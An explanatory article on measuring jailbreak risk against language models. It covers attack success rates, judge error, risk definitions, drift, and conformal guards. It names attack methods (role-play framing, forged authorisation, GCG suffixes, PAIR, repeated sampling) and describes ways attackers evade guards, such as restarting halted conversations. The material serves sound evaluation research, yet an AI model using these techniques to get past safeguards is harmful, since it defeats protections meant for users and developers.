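# Is there a stable population of jailbreak attempts to measure risk against?

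## What would it mean for jailbreak attempts to form a population?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to make an AI model produce output that its safeguards should prevent. Most of these models are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and some also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block it if it turns to something like writing malware. By early 2023, users were posting jailbreaks on a public website and voting on which worked best. Developers and outside testers now measure how often jailbreak attempts succeed and usually publish the result as a percentage.

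"Fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed" could refer to 300 prompts in a test file or, in a much broader claim, to everything that ill-intentioned users will type next year. In statistics, a population is the full set of cases that a measured rate is meant to describe. The attack population is the full set of attacks that a jailbreak test should describe, along with how often each occurs. It is far from obvious that such a population exists, or that it stays stable long enough to measure, because attackers can see what works and change what they do.

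### What a test counts

Suppose a restaurant chain tells its chatbot to keep the recipe for the house sauce secret. Someone asks "What is in the sauce?" and the chatbot refuses to answer. The same person then asks for a short play in which a retiring chef reads the recipe aloud to an apprentice, and the chatbot writes it, including the recipe. Both inputs contain the same harmful request (harmful only to the chain). The play is the attack method, a way of turning a harmful request into an input that may get past the safeguards. If the play also works for the staff's salaries and the code to the safe, with no redesign, it is a universal jailbreak.

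Researchers split attacks in the same way but name the parts differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "base harmful prompt" $P$ and a transformation $\tau$ that turns it into a new prompt $\tau(P)$. The transformation can be as slight as adding "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'" to the end. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parts the payload and the exploit.

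Somebody or something then has to decide whether the response counts as a success. This is the judge: a person, a program that searches for telltale phrases, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that the judge marks as successful. Judges make mistakes, and when successes are rare the mistakes can swamp the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for single attempts, where $\alpha$ is the true success probability:

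$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If the true success rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and mislabels 1% of failures, the expected ASR is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

Sometimes people disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. One researcher shared apparently dangerous outputs attributed to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, and counted successes among them. Anthropic counted none, answering that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.

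The unit of counting matters at least as much. Suppose a request gets through on 1% of tries and the attacker tries 392 times, a number Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published experiment. The chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%, so the same model has an ASR of 1% per attempt and 98% per request. In their own test, they used no attack method other than repetition. They put 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, fifty times each at a setting that makes its answers more random. The judge marked at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests.

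### From 300 failures to the next attack

A rate from a finished test describes that test. Using it as a forecast means treating it as an estimate of some true probability, the target quantity, and that step needs an argument. For example, if 65% of the patients in a trial survive three years on a new drug, doctors care because they expect their own patients to resemble the trial's. The result can apply to next year's patients, even though none of them took part in the trial, provided both groups come from the same population. If the trial enrolled only young patients and the clinic treats mostly old ones, the 65% is still true of the trial but nearly useless for predicting survival at the clinic.

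The simplest case for jailbreaks is a clean result. A tester draws 300 attacks at random from the attack population, tries each one once, and none succeeds. The true success rate $p$ need not be zero. If it were 0.5%, a clean run of 300 would still turn up 22% of the time. If it were 1%, a clean run would have a probability of $0.99^{300}$, about 4.9%, and that starts to look like too much luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the luck needed is exactly 5%:

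$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

For any $n$ above about 30, the bound is roughly $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. It is also the simplest honest way to support the claim that "fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed".

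The formula's result is valid only if the tester draws attacks at random, so that each kind tends to come up in proportion to its real frequency. The formula still gives 1% even if the tester chooses the attacks instead, by downloading a list of well-known jailbreaks or writing 300 of their own.

The draws must also be independent. Suppose the 300 inputs come from ten attack methods, each applied to thirty requests. In the extreme case, where each method works on every request or on none, the test contains only ten independent observations, and the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26% of methods. Real attack methods fall between that extreme and full independence, so the bound lies between 1% and 26%, and the number of inputs alone doesn't determine where.

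Attempts by human attackers are not independent either, for a different reason. The threat model in *SoK* (2026), a systematic evaluation of jailbreak robustness, includes attackers who cannot access a model's internals but read its refusals and revise their prompts after each attempt, so later attempts depend on earlier ones. One can still treat a whole session as a single draw, but then the sample consists of sessions and is usually much smaller.

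The target also has to stay the same. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that, across seven models and three attacks, the success rate of a fixed attack can rise or fall substantially with the model's operational state. Most tests attack a model that has no prior context, whereas a deployed model has usually been given some before an attack. The value of a result with no failures also depends on how well the testers looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports "zero events", reviewers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For jailbreaks, the first question is about how well the judge detects successful attacks.

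### Drift and adaptation

Statisticians summarize most of these conditions as "independent and identically distributed". Attacks are identically distributed if each one comes from the same population with the same frequencies, so that the mix of attacks in December matches the mix in June. They are independent if knowing one attack and its outcome doesn't help predict the next.

A weaker condition, exchangeability, often suffices. Cases are exchangeable if their joint probability does not depend on their order. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second slightly less likely. Jailbreak attempts would be exchangeable if one could shuffle last month's attacks together with next month's and discard the dates without losing information. Conformal methods, which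 use past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, rely on this condition.

Drift is any change over time in the mix of attacks, whatever its cause. Adaptation is only the change that attackers make in response to the defence being measured, so the same change can count as adaptation for one defence but not for another. Piet and colleagues, for example, trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Nobody was trying to evade this detector, as the study explicitly assumes, so for the detector this was drift without adaptation. But the researchers attribute the change to companies training their models against known jailbreaks, after which the successful ones evolved. For anyone measuring the models' own safety training, at least part of the same change would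 be adaptation.

If attacks drift independently of the defence, as rainfall does of a flood wall, a measurement goes stale, but the tester can draw a new sample every month and accept being a few weeks behind. This doesn't work when attackers adapt to the defence. The attacks that a developer can collect before a release come from people working against the old safeguards, and the population that matters forms only after the release, in response to the new ones. A larger sample of the old attacks makes the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate for the wrong population.

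### Four things that might be stable

At least four things about jailbreak attempts might be stable: the harmful requests, the attackers, the attack methods and the exact prompts. Any of them can stay the same while another changes, so asking only whether jailbreaks are stable is too coarse.

The exact prompts change most easily, and these changes matter least. Most of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset of Piet and colleagues are templates with a slot for the request. One popular template, "Dev Mode v2", has ChatGPT play a version of itself with a developer mode switched on. The researchers filled each slot with a different harmful request, so two prompts could use the same method and nearly the same text without being identical. A success rate can still apply when the prompts change in this way, just as a survival rate can still apply to new patients. A benchmark can also keep the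 same prompts for years, even though real attackers may have stopped using all of them.

Attack methods can change even when the set of attackers stays the same. To produce 3,000 of the jailbreaks in their dataset, the Berkeley-led team simulated daily use from the votes on JailbreakChat, a website where users rated each other's jailbreaks. Half of the simulated picks came from novices, who favour the templates with the most votes, and half from experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest. Although that split never changed, the mix of the 76 templates changed a great deal as one favourite after another grew to dominate the daily sample. The votes are real, but the simulated usage is a guess based on them, and the constant set of attackers is an assumption.

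The population of attempts can also change when new attackers take up an existing method. Under a draft severity scale from Anthropic, a jailbreak gets no points for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work and a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full points if it is already public. When someone posts such a technique, the people able to use it go from a few specialists to anyone with a browser, and its frequency in the attack population presumably rises sharply, even though the technique itself is the same.

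The harmful requests are the part of jailbreak attempts most likely to stay stable, since people who want malware this year will probably want it next year. The dataset of Piet and colleagues can't show whether they do, because the researchers assigned most of the requests to the templates themselves. A request can also become less harmful even if its wording stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real software flaw. In December 2021, this would have been a serious jailbreak if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero.

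For a forecast of the success rate per attempt to hold, the requests and methods must therefore keep roughly the same frequencies, and the attackers roughly the same skill and patience, but no individual prompt has to recur.

### Who needs the answer

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw a commercial model, Fable 5. Three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, having learned that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but acknowledged that someone would probably find one eventually.

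Thousands of hours with no universal jailbreak amount to zero observed events, but hours are not random draws from a population, so there is no $n$ to use in the $3/n$ bound. The result is decent evidence that skilled people found the search hard. A developer deciding on release also wants to know how many attacks will succeed once the public has access. Even a true random sample with 0 successes in 300 attempts would give an upper bound of 1%, which allows for 10,000 successes in a year with a million attempts. If attackers adapt after release, even that bound may not hold. Waiting has downsides too. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up.

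Outsiders can judge which attempts a jailbreak statistic covers only from its published wording. When the government lifted its order on June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only attempts that use that one technique, but a reader who remembers only "99%" will assume it covers far more. It also doesn't show how well the classifier would work against someone who has encountered it and varies the technique. Misreading the figure matters because Anthropic itself had judged the same underlying model too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from an American nonprofit, concluded that if people can easily jailbreak those safeguards, Fable 5 could itself pose a national security risk.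 Anthropic replied to the Amazon report that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which addresses how much harm one successful jailbreak does but not how often attempts succeed. The company also acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act.

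## How have researchers defined the risk that is being measured?

Researchers have used several definitions of the risk that a jailbreak test estimates. Most are an average over attacks, a worst case over attacks, or the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts. These definitions can give very different numbers for the same model on the same day.

Suppose people want four secrets from the restaurant chain's chatbot and know three attack methods: the play about the retiring chef, a forged note from a manager authorising the answer, and a request in a foreign language. Each cell of the table gives the chance that a single attempt with one method obtains one secret.

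| Harmful request | Play | Forged note | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauce recipe | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Staff salaries | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Supplier prices | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Code to the safe | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Write $p(x,a)$ for the number in the cell for request $x$ and attack method $a$. Let $D$ be the distribution of requests (how often each one comes up) and $Q$ the distribution of attack methods. If all four requests are equally common, and so are all three methods wherever $Q$ matters, the table gives these risks:

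| Definition | What the attacker does | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Picks a method at random and tries once | 10% |
| Best single method | Uses the play for everything, once | 15% |
| Worst case | Picks the best method for each request and tries once | 25% |
| Budget of 3 | Tries each method once | 28% |
| Budget of 3 | Tries the best method for each request three times | 51% |
| Budget of 10 | Picks a method at random each time | 55% |

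### Average risk

The average is the simplest definition:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\,[\,p(x,a)\,]$$

This is one form of robust risk, the expected rate of harmful output when requests come from a stated distribution and attacks from a stated set or distribution. It matches the definition of attack success rate (ASR) in *SoK*, the fraction of adversarial prompts that get past the safeguards, provided the prompts come from $D$ and $Q$. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the name is misleading, because published figures usually give the fraction of goals the attacker achieved. A tester who tries each of the twelve combinations in the table once will succeed with about 10% of the prompts but get about 28% of the secrets.

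Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) wrote *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* for the industry consortium MLCommons. They gave 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first undisguised and then rewritten with eleven published attack methods. Each attempt was a single prompt, so the attacker could not respond to a refusal. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them, and they call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the "Resilience Gap".

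$D$ and $Q$ are harder to identify in this test. The team ran about 12,000 prompts on twelve models and kept the prompts that at least two models answered unsafely. They then favoured prompts that most models handled safely, and two reviewers picked 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, preferring short, direct requests that were easy to rewrite. For each attack, the team chose the settings that worked best against three models. This is a sensible way to find prompts on which an attack can make a visible difference, but it does not produce a random sample of what people send to chatbots. The eleven attacks also seem to count about equally, although there is no particular reason to expect attackers to use them equally often.

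Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the tester divides the attacks into methods. If the tester counts two versions of the play as separate methods, the average in the restaurant example rises from 10% to 11.25%, even though the chatbot and the attackers haven't changed.

Averaging over models also hides differences. The three smaller models in the benchmark had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the rewritten prompts, errors by the judge, and a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

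### The worst case over an allowed set

A security engineer may object that it doesn't matter how popular an attack is if a determined attacker can simply choose the one that works. The worst-case definition replaces the average over methods with a maximum:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A(x)} p(x,a)\Big]$$

$A(x)$ is the set of attacks that the attacker may use on request $x$. The worst-case risk no longer depends on the distribution $Q$, which removes a large part of the population problem, but it still depends on $D$. If 70% of the requests are for the sauce recipe and the other three secrets get 10% each, the worst-case risk is 40%. If 70% are for the code to the safe, it is 10%. The attacker always picks the best method in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what people ask for.

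One could remove $D$ by also taking the maximum over requests, which gives 50% here. For a real model, the figure would approach 100% as soon as someone found one request and one method that reliably worked together. It would then no longer distinguish a model with one weakness from a model with thousands.

Which methods the allowed set includes matters even more. Suppose someone invents a fourth method that works 90% of the time on every request, but only 1% of attempts use it. The average risk rises from 10% to 10.8%, while the worst-case risk rises from 25% to 90%. A tester who relies on the worst case therefore needs to know that the new method exists, but not how common it is.

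Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, made an early attempt to build a defence around this definition. Earlier defences had mostly targeted one or a few attacks. Their attacker could switch freely between jailbreaks until one worked, limited only by the maximum length of the input and by the parts of it that users cannot edit. In the notation used here, the aim was to choose the defence $d$ that makes the worst-case risk as small as possible:

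$$\min_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A(x)} p_d(x,a)\Big]$$

Formally, the set $A(x)$ contained every modification that fits within the length limit. That set is too large to search, so in practice the researchers used three attacks: handwritten jailbreaks from JailbreakChat and two automated methods, GCG and PAIR. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to the request, while PAIR has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt. The defence was a short string added to the model's input. The algorithm repeatedly selected the attack that worked best against the current defensive string and adjusted the string to resist it.

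On JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, the defence cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 from 50% to 6%. The researchers then tested it on HarmBench, a larger set of requests, using six attacks, four of which had not been used to build the defence. The average success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. The new attacks can't fully explain this smaller drop, because PAIR was one of the three attacks used to build the defence, and its success rate on HarmBench fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. The two benchmarks may differ in their judges and attack settings as well as their requests, so this isn't a clean experiment. Still, it shows that a low success rate for a known attack may mean little once the rest of the test changes.

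The theoretical part of the paper has a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues show that if the attacker is known, results on a sample of requests should carry over to new requests from the same distribution, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. For an unknown attacker, the result depends on the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the one used in training, and nobody knows that probability in advance. (The printed theorem adds this probability to the guaranteed improvement, whereas the accompanying explanation has the defence getting worse as it rises.)

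Testing can only give a lower bound on worst-case risk, because the best of three attacks can't be more successful than the best attack in a larger set that contains all three. If the allowed set is every possible input, the worst-case risk of a fixed model doesn't depend on which attacks are popular, so in that sense it is stable. But testers can't show that it is low just by trying attacks.

Research on image classifiers and similar systems had already produced a compromise between the average and the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) requires a classifier to be right under most small changes to an input, and tolerates failures on up to a fraction $\rho$ of them. Applied to jailbreaks, this standard would count a request as unsafe if more than a fraction $\rho$ of randomly drawn attempts succeed, so a few unusual attacks could no longer determine the result. With a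 tolerance of 5%, three of the four restaurant secrets are unsafe, and with 15%, only the recipe is. But the attempts must be drawn from a distribution over attacks, so the definition depends on $Q$ again.

### Risk within a budget of attempts

Real attackers can usually try again. If the attempts on a request are independent and use methods $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the chance that at least one of them succeeds, averaged over requests, is

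$$R_k = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}\big(1-p(x,a_j)\big)\Big]$$

The average success rate of a single attempt is not enough to determine the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose two models both have an average rate of 1%, but on the first every request has a 1% chance of succeeding at each attempt, while on the second one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker will have succeeded on 63% of requests with the first model and still only 1% with the second. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, concludes more generally that the spread of success probabilities across requests determines the risk at any number of attempts.

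Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in an experiment with 100 requests and two Llama 2 models. They varied the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more random as it is raised. The success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% at almost every temperature, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts went up as the temperature rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

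Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of extrapolation. They write the success rate after $N$ attempts per request as ASR@$N$ and assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$ this gives

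$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The fraction is just a constant, and what matters is the power of $N$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken.

The researchers made 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

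They also found that the choice of budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals worked less often on the first attempt than suffixes written by a specially trained model. By the fifteenth attempt, the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on about 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes. A claim that one attack is stronger than another, or that a model is safer against it, may therefore hold only at some budgets.

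The extrapolation goes from 100 attempts to 1,000 by the same attacker, on the same requests, against the same model. Feng and colleagues say that the fitted parameters depend on the chosen requests and test set-up, and may change if the requests do. The formula treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't describe someone who reads each refusal and learns from it.

Researchers disagree on whether repetition should make success easier or harder. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if all $k$ evaluations find the output harmful, rather than if at least one does. If each of three independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time and all three succeed 12.5% of the time. In their tests, measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they went from one evaluation to ten. The fall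 vanished when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it mostly reflects inconsistent judging. The stricter count suits an attacker who needs a jailbreak to work reliably, but someone who needs a set of dangerous instructions only once needs just one success.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots risk against the amount of computation an attacker uses, because a count of attempts gives a one-line prompt the same weight as an hour of automated search.

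### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a framework, which they call a probabilistic threat model, in which the tester has to state the target quantity before measuring it. They write the model as $\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C})$. The success criteria $s$ define which responses truly count as harmful. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of harmful requests, called $D$ above. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover everything else about the attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints. The tester must also choose how to combine several attempts on one request into a single verdict. Depending on this choice, the framework yields the single-attempt rate, the chance of any success in $k$ attempts, or the success rate of the best single method.

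Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a good comparison with the drug trial mentioned earlier, in which 65% of patients on the new treatment survive for three years, against 40% of a second group on the standard treatment. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one could not show that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part. They call this first requirement, that both groups be measured on the same outcome, conceptual coherence. The second, measurement validity, is that the test must measure the quantity the tester defined. A precise definition isn't enough. A tester could define a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

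They give an example in which the first requirement fails. Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation in 2023, reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, while GCG succeeded on 31%. For GCG, they took the last of 500 search steps and generated one response. For their own attack, they generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. These are the 392 tries that turn a 1% chance of success into 98%. The 89% and 31% figures therefore don't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack, though it may well be. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the strings from its earlier steps.

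The repetition experiment mentioned earlier, in which 83% of undisguised requests eventually got through, was designed to make a similar comparison. The requests came from a study by Chu and colleagues, in which the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached an 88% success rate against the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the methods apparently did no better than repeating the undisguised request.

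Some of the 160 requests were harmless, so the 83% can't be taken as a rate of harm. One was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one whose answer would clearly break the policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly fine. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model should answer harmless questions, but doing so worsens its score on such a test.

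Judges can distort a comparison even when the requests are good. Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The expected measured success rates are then 46% and 60%, so the second model looks considerably worse, though the two are equally vulnerable. Something like this happens in practice. For one attack, a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

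Repeated attempts greatly increase the effect of judge errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then 392 attempts will produce at least one false success for 98% of requests, even on a model that never responds harmfully. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labellers rated only 1,437 of 6,642 responses harmful, although an automated judge had flagged them all. Four other judges did barely better than chance on average. This probably overstates the problem, since the sample left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, but the attack success rate depends on the flagged responses. In one comparison, an attack that makes random changes to the text and tries up to 10,000 times had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

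This casts some doubt on the reversal that Feng and colleagues found, because that result used the same kind of random changes and one of the judges that did badly in the audit. Their formula describes the attacker, the model and the judge together, so the curve includes any false alarms. Some of the apparent growth in risk between 1 and 1,000 attempts may come from the judge having more chances to be wrong.

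### Who attacks, and when

All of these formulas depend on facts about attackers that a tester often has to guess. The average depends on the frequencies in $Q$. The worst case assumes that the attacker already knows which method suits each request and uses it, which describes an expert better than a curious teenager. The budgeted definition gives every attacker the same number of attempts, $k$. If 90% of attackers in the restaurant example try once and 10% try a hundred times, picking methods at random, then 16.5% of them get what they want, compared with 10% if everyone tried once and 75% if everyone tried a hundred times.

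The distribution of requests has the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that comparing a model's failure rates for categories such as crime and adult content makes sense if both sets of requests come from real conversations with users. The difference then reflects how often the model fails in each category in actual use. If the dataset's creators made up the requests, one category may contain easier requests than the other.

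The formulas also have no time variable. Adding a subscript $t$ to write $D_t$, $Q_t$ and $A_t(x)$ for the requests, attack frequencies and allowed attacks at a given time makes it easier to see how the definitions differ. If the allowed set contains all publicly known attacks, it grows as people publish new ones, so the worst-case risk of an unchanged model cannot fall as long as the request frequencies stay the same. The average risk can rise or fall as attackers change methods. For example, it can fall if they drop a method that works for a more fashionable one that doesn't.

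Adding a date still isn't enough if attackers respond to the defence. Suppose the restaurant chain blocks the play completely. If attackers keep using each method as often as before, a third of them use one that no longer works, and the average risk falls from 10% to 5%. If that third switches to the other two methods in equal numbers, the risk is 7.5%. To calculate the 7.5%, the tester needs $Q_t(d)$, the distribution of attacks once the defence is in place. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ in the probabilistic threat model can include an assumption about how attackers will respond, but the tester still has to supply it.

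## What do statistical guarantees assume about future attacks?

Some recent defences come with theorems whose guarantees still depend on an assumption about how attackers will behave. A developer can guarantee, for example, that a guard will stop at least 95% of attacks whatever their distribution, provided that the next attack comes from the same distribution as the ones the developer used to set up the guard. Other guarantees drop this condition and assume instead that every attack has a particular form.

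### How Conf-Guard sets its threshold

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a guard for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, where each message may look harmless by itself. After every turn, the guard scores the conversation so far, and a low score means a jailbreak is likely. The score can come from any existing jailbreak classifier. The researchers also use a second score, which measures how far the latest turn is from a collection of benign turns. If the score is at or below a threshold $\lambda$, the guard withholds the latest response and ends the conversation. A higher threshold stops more jailbreaks but also more harmless conversations.

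To choose the threshold, the developer needs a calibration set of $n$ malicious conversations, each with a label for the turn at which the model first gives a harmful response. The guard halts a conversation in time if the user never sees that response. The developer picks a target $\gamma$, such as 95%, and then takes the lowest threshold at which the guard halts enough of the calibration conversations in time:

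$$\hat\lambda=\min\{\lambda:\ \text{number halted in time at }\lambda\ \geq\ (n+1)\,\gamma\}$$

With 199 conversations and a target of 95%, the guard must halt $200\times 0.95=190$ of them in time. The developer raises the threshold until the guard reaches that number, and accepts the other nine as misses.

The proof comes down to ranking. For every malicious conversation there is a lowest threshold that would have stopped it in time. Suppose the developer sorts these 199 values and sets the guard to the 190th. A new malicious conversation arrives with a value of its own. If all 200 conversations are exchangeable, the new value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, and the guard halts the conversation in time if the rank is 190 or lower. The chance of that is 190/200, or 95%. In general,

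$$P(\text{the guard halts conversation } n+1 \text{ in time})\ \geq\ \gamma$$

so the attack success rate is at most $1-\gamma$, here 5%.

This argument holds even if the score is useless, but the threshold then ends up so high that the guard halts nearly every conversation, including the harmless ones. A very small calibration set can have the same effect. With 18 conversations and a 95% target, the guard would have to stop 18.05 of the 18, so it can meet the target only by halting everything.

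The share of benign conversations the guard has to halt is therefore more informative, and it depends heavily on the attacks. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the guard to halt 5% of benign conversations, the attack success rate was 3.4% on one set of machine-generated attacks and 47.2% on a set written by human testers. The two sets also used different benign conversations and target models, so the attackers may not explain the whole difference. Still, meeting a 95% target on the human-written attacks would mean halting many benign conversations. With one of the better classifiers, a guard that halted 15% of them still let 19% of those attacks through.

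The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For any one set of 199, the true share of attacks the guard stops typically differs from 95% by about 1.5 percentage points, and it is below 95% a little under half the time.

### Who the next attacker is

Zhang and colleagues argue that people easily mistake exchangeability for a stronger assumption than it is. It applies to whole conversations, not to the turns within them. They imagine a finite pool of attackers, from which the developer picks one at random and asks her to try to jailbreak the model. She can change tactics after every refusal. If the developer picks each attacker in the same way, the conversations are exchangeable no matter how each attacker adapts. Zhang and colleagues suggest a developer could do this by hiring randomly selected red teams, people who attack a system to test it.

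This properly accounts for attackers who revise their prompts after a refusal, but it depends heavily on the pool of testers. The theorem covers conversation 200 if another hired tester holds it. After release, attackers select themselves instead of being drawn from a list of contractors. They include fraudsters, bored students and state-backed hackers, and the developer doesn't know how many of each there are.

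In the experiments, the pool was narrower still. For four of the six datasets, a language model played the attacker and was told to use one of 13 published strategies on one of ten topics. For the other two, the researchers took prompts that human testers had written earlier and replayed them to a new model, so the testers couldn't adapt them to its answers. In three of the six datasets, the target model was told to prioritise compliance over safety.

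Calibration and test conversations came from the same source in each dataset, so the setup more or less ensured that they were exchangeable. The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting. This is good evidence that the method works when its exchangeability assumption is true, but it does little to show that the assumption will hold for future attacks by unknown people.

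One experiment deliberately broke the assumption by calibrating the guard on ten of the strategies and testing it on the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for example when the score came from Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2. The change was fairly mild, because the three "new" strategies were already published and the same language model carried them out. Zhang and colleagues list the constant invention of new techniques as one of the two main limitations of their work.

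Another problem is that the attackers talked to an unguarded model, and the researchers scored the transcripts afterwards. This is partly unavoidable, because the calibration conversations determine the guard's threshold and so must take place before the guard is finished. But once the guard is in use, an attacker whose conversation suddenly ends can open a new one and avoid whatever seems to have triggered the halt. Even if the developer sampled the same contractor again, her next conversation might look quite different from her last.

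The theorem also covers only one conversation at a time. If an attacker starts 20 conversations and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

The true figure is lower if a few attackers account for most of the successes, but the theorem includes no assumption about how the attempts are related. Without one, the best available bound is the sum of the 20 probabilities, which is 100%, so the guarantee doesn't limit the risk across 20 attempts.

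A developer could fix this by treating all of one attacker's conversations in a week as a single case, and counting the case as stopped only if the guard halts every successful jailbreak in time. But the developer would then need 199 of these week-long cases instead of 199 conversations, and would probably have to set a much stricter threshold.

### Certifying a prompt instead of a threshold

Some guards don't produce a score on which to set a threshold. For example, a developer can turn a general-purpose language model into a guard by writing a system prompt (standing instructions) that describes what to block, and the model then answers only "block" or "allow". In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) look for a system prompt whose missed-attack rate is below a chosen limit. They call such a guard a judge, but it blocks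 attacks rather than deciding whether an attack in a test succeeded.

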